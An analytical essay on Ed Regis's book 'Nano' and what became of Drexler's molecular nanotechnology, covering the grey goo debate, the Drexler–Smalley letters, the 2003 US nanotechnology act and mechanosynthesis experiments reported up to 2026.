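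Kramer and Bateson have the better argument. Unemployed people and rioters are poor evidence about a world of plenty, because losing a job usually means losing income and status as well as something to do. Csikszentmihalyi's retired people are more relevant, but Kramer could point to others who enjoy retirement. Regis sensibly added that nothing in nanotechnology would stop people from working, that there would still be waiters and judges, and that once anyone could make a Hope diamond, the stylish thing to wear would be handmade wrought iron. Drexler had dealt with the worry in one sentence in 1986, asking how runners regard cars and how painters regard cameras.

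Regis concluded that nobody could know in advance whether nanotechnology would be a godsend or a disaster, and that people might not agree even afterwards. He compared the question to the weather on a given day fifty years from now, which nobody can work out before the day arrives. He may well be right, but people can prepare without such a forecast, as engineers do when they build flood defences without knowing when a flood will come.

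### How grey goo spread, and what Drexler changed

Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay in *Wired*, brought the scenario to a wider public. Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had enjoyed *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, but when he reread it he was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. He now thought the risks were greater than Drexler had believed and some of the safeguards were naive. He wrote that grey goo could come from "a simple laboratory accident". Above all, he feared that self-replicating machines would let individuals cause mass destruction, since they would need knowledge but no rare materials or large factories.

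Joy had stopped worrying about nanotechnology for a decade because physicists had told him it might not work. He changed his mind when he heard that circuits made from single molecules had become practical, and came to think assemblers were quite likely within twenty years. The news was weak evidence for assemblers, since a molecular circuit does not have to build anything, let alone copy itself.

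Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in 2002. In it, according to University of Toronto Magazine, swarms of tiny flying robots evolve and infect people. Drexler's chapter includes measures against this kind of evolution, and the goo he described could do harm without hunting people.

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe exponential manufacturing" (abstract reprinted in Foresight Institute, *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators*, 2004). They argued that molecular manufacturing needs no free-living replicators. Tiny arms fixed inside a desktop factory would make small parts, which larger machines would join together. The factory could make the parts for another factory, so production could still grow exponentially. But it would need purified raw materials and could not move about, and an arm removed from it would be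 as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. Regis's meat machine, with its tracks and rollers, was already closer to this kind of factory than to a swarm of replicators.

The Institute of Physics announced the paper in *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), in which Phoenix said a runaway replicator could only result from "a deliberate and difficult engineering process". Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" from the greater danger of an arms race with new weapons. He still thought he had been right to mention the risks, but wished he had picked a less catchy name and described desktop factories sooner.

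Drexler had an obvious interest in calming people, since he believed that fear of grey goo had held back research. The argument still works well for accidents, because a manufacturer has no reason to give its equipment the ability to forage, and nobody is likely to add that by mistake. It works less well for malice, because the history of computer viruses suggests that some people will build destructive machines that copy themselves without any commercial reason to do so. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that such machines were possible and wanted governments to prohibit them.

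Few people now seem to take the danger very seriously. Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, an undated explainer, describes a broad consensus that replicating unaided in the open air would be extraordinarily difficult at best. The personal blog Intermittent Conjecture (2025), citing later analyses, also called the risk quite small. A blog is weak evidence of expert opinion, though this one agrees with Freitas and Phoenix about accidents. People may also be unworried partly because they doubt the technology is coming. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA*, a researcher with a relevant doctorate offers a "wild guess" of 1–2 per cent for advanced nanotechnology within a couple of decades, excluding the possibility that transformative AI speeds up the work.

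### Waiting to see

*Nano, Ed Regis*, a reader's review, treated the book as a pamphlet on why people should be prepared. By December 2001, Regis himself had lost patience with preparing. When Nanotechnology Now asked him that month what the public could do about dangers such as grey goo, he answered that people should forget about nanotechnology scenarios, "good or bad", and concern themselves with other things. He thought there had been too much theorising and hardly any progress to justify it. If the revolution ever came, he said, people could adapt to it afterwards, as they had to heart transplants, video recorders and cloned sheep.

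Regis returned to the subject in 2009 with *Molecular Manufacturing*, his answer to Edge's question about what would change everything. He dismissed Crichton's predatory swarms in half a sentence and again named idle time as the drawback. "There is only so much golf you can play", he wrote, though he thought geniuses and creators would be fine.

Waiting is a reasonable policy for the danger Regis took seriously, that abundance would make people miserable. If it did, they could go back to work, change how they lived or switch off the meat machine, and by then they would know far more about the problem than anyone could beforehand. Waiting is also reasonable for everything on his 2001 list, because none of those inventions could destroy the people who were supposed to adapt to it.

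Regis's argument against preparing fails for the danger Drexler described. Drexler wrote that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers", because nobody would be left to learn from them. Even a small chance of such an accident can justify some preparation, and Regis's complaint about slow progress only affects how much to prepare and how soon. Regis had a fair point about waste, since much of the early worry concerned free-living machines that Drexler later decided were unnecessary. But Drexler and his colleagues worked that out by the kind of theorising Regis wanted to stop, before anyone had built a replicator. If they are right that fixed factories work better, a ban on free-living replicators would hardly hinder honest manufacturers.

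## How the forecasts in "Nano" held up

Regis opens his *Reason* adaptation of *Nano* at a Senate hearing in Washington on 26 June 1992. Drexler arrives alone and at his own expense, carrying a box of 50 copies of his nine-page statement. Al Gore, who chairs the subcommittee and is days away from becoming Bill Clinton's running mate, already knows the subject. He cites Feynman's talk as evidence that the research breakthroughs "have long since occurred", then asks when it will all happen. Drexler dislikes the question but has an answer ready: "15 years would not be surprising for major, large-scale applications."

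Fifteen years from the hearing was 2007. Drexler had hedged by saying that this timing would not be surprising, rather than that it was likely. Regis made it sound like a deadline, writing that if Drexler was right, paychecks, disease, ageing, poverty and hunger would all be gone in the time it takes a baby to reach adolescence. Atkins, reviewing the book for Times Higher Education, counted the fifteen years from its publication and got 2010. Hyde guessed that nothing would happen before 2010 and that by 2020 "all bets are off". He was right about 2010, but his guess about 2020 was so vague that it could hardly be wrong.

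Regis had made a better forecast in the 1990 interview that Henson reposted. He mentioned a slogan among enthusiasts that nanotechnology would take thirty years with luck and ten without it. He called both figures "wildly optimistic" and did not expect it within fifty years, or before 2040. In the adaptation he included Drexler's forecast of fifteen years but left out his own.

### Regis loses patience

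In December 2001, with more than half of the fifteen years gone, Regis complained to Nanotechnology Now about the field's "snail's pace". He said it had produced conferences, theories, simulations, newsletters, study groups, and "matching grants and unmatching grants", but he had seen no substantial progress. He also claimed that he had never had any expectations about where the field would be by then, which is hard to reconcile with the 1990 interview. His complaint was mostly fair. Hla's group had used a microscope tip to carry out a chemical reaction in 2000, but nobody had built any part of an assembler.

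In 2004 Regis profiled Drexler for *Wired*. By then he described Drexler as an outcast from the field Drexler had named, and thought that only experiments could settle whether Drexler's machines were possible. In *Wired article on Drexler*, a post on the Foresight Institute's website, a reader called JohnFaith complained that the profile quoted people who said molecular manufacturing couldn't be done but didn't mention that living things build with molecules all the time. If so, the omission was odd, because one of Regis's best arguments in *Nano* had been that a cow does this.

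Regis returned to that argument in his 2009 answer for Edge, this time citing whales, dinosaurs and sumo wrestlers, all of which grow from something microscopic. But he thought the word "nanotechnology" had been "co-opted, corrupted, and reduced" until it meant little more than small-particle chemistry. His examples included ski wax, lipstick and a $420 face cream with gold in it. He noted that Smalley had spent his last years arguing that chemistry ruled out the original idea, and wrote that nobody knew whether Smalley was right.

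### Smalley changes his mind

Richard Smalley is one of the most encouraging people in *Nano*. In November 1993 Rice University announced a "nanotechnology initiative" with its own building, and Smalley was the main force behind it. He told Regis he was "a fan" of Drexler, and he had given the university's board of governors copies of Drexler's books to explain what he thought the future would be.

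Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and gave the keynote at a Foresight conference a year later. Pescovitz asked him there what stood in the way of assemblers, and Smalley named two problems, "fat fingers and sticky fingers" (*Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*).

The first problem is that an assembler's fingers, which are themselves made of atoms, would be too big to fit in the space where they have to work. When a new atom joins a structure, Smalley said, the 10 or 20 atoms around it also have to move in just the right way. Each can move in three directions, so the fingers would have to control up to 60 separate motions. The second problem is that an atom may bond to the finger that holds it and not come off, which Garfinkel had also pointed out in 1990.

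Smalley also doubted the promise of abundance, which depended on an assembler fitting into a cubic micron, so that billions would fit into a coffee cup. If an assembler needed a cubic centimetre, a trillion times as much space, the cup would hold only a few hundred, and they would take years to make anything.

Yet in 1997 Smalley still thought the problem could be solved by putting a catalyst or an enzyme at the end of the finger. "I think you can do it", he said. Four years later he wrote *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* for Scientific American. According to its subtitle, "the simple answer" to how soon we will see Drexler's robots "is never".

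Smalley's chemical argument had changed much less than his conclusion. Joy's essay about grey goo had appeared in between, and according to *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), Smalley believed that talk about such dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. That may explain why he became so much firmer, though it has no bearing on whether he was right.

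Baum's article introduced four letters between the two men in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler wrote first and said he had never proposed such fingers. He said an assembler would position reactive molecules without fingers, as enzymes and ribosomes do. Smalley took the mention of enzymes as a concession. He replied that enzymes need water, and that nothing that works in water can make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials that modern technology depends on. He asked Drexler to describe any enzyme chemistry he had that worked without water.

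Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and need no liquid, because conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so they need nothing extra to hold them. Keeping molecules away from everything they shouldn't touch would also prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, an engineer could change the conditions or choose to make something else.

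Smalley was not satisfied. He wrote that pushing two molecules together would certainly cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, just as pushing a boy and a girl together doesn't make them fall in love. He suspected that an arm could reliably perform only "a very, very short list" of reactions. He ended by accusing Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children".

Drexler's argument about fingers was stronger than Smalley's. Chemists run useful reactions every day without controlling any of Smalley's 60 motions, so an arm that controls a few of them would not obviously do worse. Smalley himself had told Regis that he wanted to build a pair of "nanofingers". But Smalley's point about the short list was good, and Drexler's reply did not answer it. An engineer can always choose another target, but that helps only if enough targets are left to build a machine from. Neither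 man could say how long the list was, because in 2003 hardly anyone had tried to compile one.

### The study that Congress dropped

Congress had come close to asking whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The House Committee on Science's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003) called for a study within three years to identify the main barriers and seek a consensus on feasibility. If molecular manufacturing was feasible, the study was also to estimate when it might be possible on a commercial scale and recommend a research agenda. The House passed the bill on 7 May by 405 votes to 19, according to the NIH's *H.R. 766 Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*.

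The Senate passed a different version, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), on 18 November. The House accepted it two days later, and it became law on 3 December, the same week that the Drexler–Smalley letters appeared. Congress now wanted a study only of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules come together by themselves. A writer in The New Atlantis complained that this made the study useless, since chemists had already achieved self-assembly. The Act still asked whether the country needed guidelines for "self-replicating nanoscale machines", but not whether anyone could build them.

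The NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, had lobbied for the change. In Semiconductor Digest's *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures?* (2004), Nathan Tinker, the Alliance's executive vice president, said its leaders had told Senator John McCain's staff that the section on molecular manufacturing was a problem, and that the government should concentrate on technologies with a likely market within about 15 years. Tinker asked what anyone would learn for the $5 million people were talking about, beyond what was already in Drexler's writings and the Foresight conference proceedings. The Alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, mocked the idea that a "devious cabal" had removed the study. But in remarks quoted in Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, he said of the new wording, "we already know what the bill asks for is possible".

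Drexler's supporters got some of what they had wanted. The review committee held a workshop in February 2005, agreed that self-assembly works, and decided to examine the broader question as well. In *Molecular Self-Assembly* (National Research Council, 2006), the committee accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science but found them hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. It said that no one could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems, or the range of reactions they could perform. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets, which appeared 54 years before the first satellite.

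Tinker's question was therefore fair. A longer study would probably have faced the same lack of experiments. The committee recommended funding researchers who could do them, and Regis had concluded much the same in *Wired*.

### What exists in 2026

Thirty-four years after the hearing, nobody has built an assembler or a working arm for one. None of the larger promises that depended on assemblers has come true in the way Regis described.

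No kitchen has a meat machine. The closest product on sale is cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells in steel tanks, so living cells still assemble it. Extreme poverty has fallen a long way since 1992, though hundreds of millions of people remain extremely poor. It fell mainly because China, India and other countries grew richer with ordinary farms and factories.

No machine can enter a cell and repair it, and nobody has revived a frozen cryonics patient. But medicine has found another way to treat one of Regis's examples, sickle-cell anaemia. He had used it to show that disease is a matter of misplaced molecules, because a single wrong amino acid in haemoglobin causes it. In late 2023 British and American regulators approved a gene-editing treatment. Doctors take out some of the patient's blood stem cells, edit a gene so that the cells make the fetal form of haemoglobin,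 and put them back. The fetal haemoglobin compensates for the faulty form, but the treatment doesn't correct the wrong amino acid.

The routes that were supposed to lead to assemblers have done much better. In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington made a protein with a shape unknown in nature, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer. Researchers now do much of this work with AI programs. Drexler had said the hard problem was designing a protein chain that folds correctly, and researchers have now largely solved it for many simple shapes. In 2006 Paul Rothemund at the California Institute of Technology folded long strands of DNA into flat shapes, including smiley faces about 100 nanometres across. Others have since made DNA boxes that open and DNA arms that swing.

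Drexler's proof in *Nano* relied on each step paying for itself. The steps did, but they mostly led to more proteins and DNA, because people could use those. Drexler had seen the difficulty by 2003, when he told Smalley that "a collection of uncoordinated science projects" could not achieve molecular manufacturing and that it would need a planned engineering effort. This is a big change from his position in *Nano* that hardly anyone could avoid the revolution.

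When Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, started his web page *Nanotechnology* (1995), he expected molecular machines to transform the world. By March 2004 he no longer did. In July 2026 he added that molecular technology keeps improving, but not in the way Drexler proposed, and that he doesn't think this is because people were too stupid or stubborn to follow Drexler's approach. Even researchers whom Drexler inspired ended up with projects that were "wet, stochastic and dirty", more like biology than clockwork. Shalizi still strongly recommends *Engines of Creation*, and believes that without it real nanotechnology would have come later or not at all. Smalley's first letter gives this some support, since he wrote that reading the book in 1991 had started his own work in the field.

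### Carbon atoms in Ottawa

The dry, mechanical route has finally produced some experiments too, from CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, where Freitas and Merkle have worked on the project. According to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a conference announcement, the company was called Nanofactory Corporation until the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017. Drexler is not an author of the main carbon paper, and in recent years he has written mostly about AI.

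Nobody knows exactly how the last few atoms are arranged on the tip of an ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that swaps the roles of probe and surface. The workpiece is the flat silicon end of the moving probe, and the tools are tall molecules standing on the surface opposite. Each molecule can act as a microscope tip to image the workpiece, and can also react with it.

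Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used this method to add carbon. Their tool molecule has three legs and a rigid cage, with two carbon atoms on top under a protective iodine atom. They first knocked two hydrogen atoms off the silicon with voltage pulses, which left a reactive spot. Then they removed the iodine, lined the tool up with the spot and set the voltage to zero, so that only mechanical force drove the reaction. They brought the surfaces together and pulled them apart repeatedly, 0.05 nanometres closer each time, until the image showed that the tool had lost its carbon. In their simulations, the carbon bonds to the silicon as the surfaces approach, and its bond to the tool breaks as they separate.

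They placed nine of these carbon pairs in the shape of an X. They also put one pair on top of another, making a chain of four carbon atoms. The longest build with published success rates had four steps, which worked in 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of attempts.

*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue et al., 2026) reported both adding carbon and removing silicon. The original tool sometimes did one and sometimes the other, according to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an essay from a cryonics publication. A version with a different atom in the cage and shorter legs removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin.

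Biostasis has a stake in this, since cryonics patients need something to repair them, but its writer is right that the results favour Drexler over Smalley on the main point. The tools have no fingers, work on dry surfaces in a vacuum, and release the carbon. In his open letter, Drexler quoted a remark by Smalley that describes both men fairly well: scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, while those who call it impossible are "probably wrong".

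Smalley's list is still short, however. The company has reported removing hydrogen, silicon and carbon atoms, putting a pair of carbon atoms on silicon, and adding another pair to the first. That is far short of an arm of four million atoms. Multiplying the success rates of the four steps in the build gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing the whole sequence correctly. Even at 97 per cent per step, a sequence of a hundred steps would succeed only about one time in twenty, whereas Drexler had calculated one mistake in 10¹⁵.

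The researchers can check each result by microscope before going on, and in one case they found a stray silicon atom and removed it. Such checks will help with structures of a few dozen atoms, but they are far too slow for a factory. In the carbon work, one of the most common errors was that the tool pulled off a nearby hydrogen atom instead of delivering its carbon. Cowie and colleagues think the tool may bend sideways, which is the problem Drexler's thick, stiff arm was supposed to prevent. Each tool molecule also delivers its carbon only once before the researchers have to move to a fresh one, whereas an assembler arm would have to reload itself millions of times a second.
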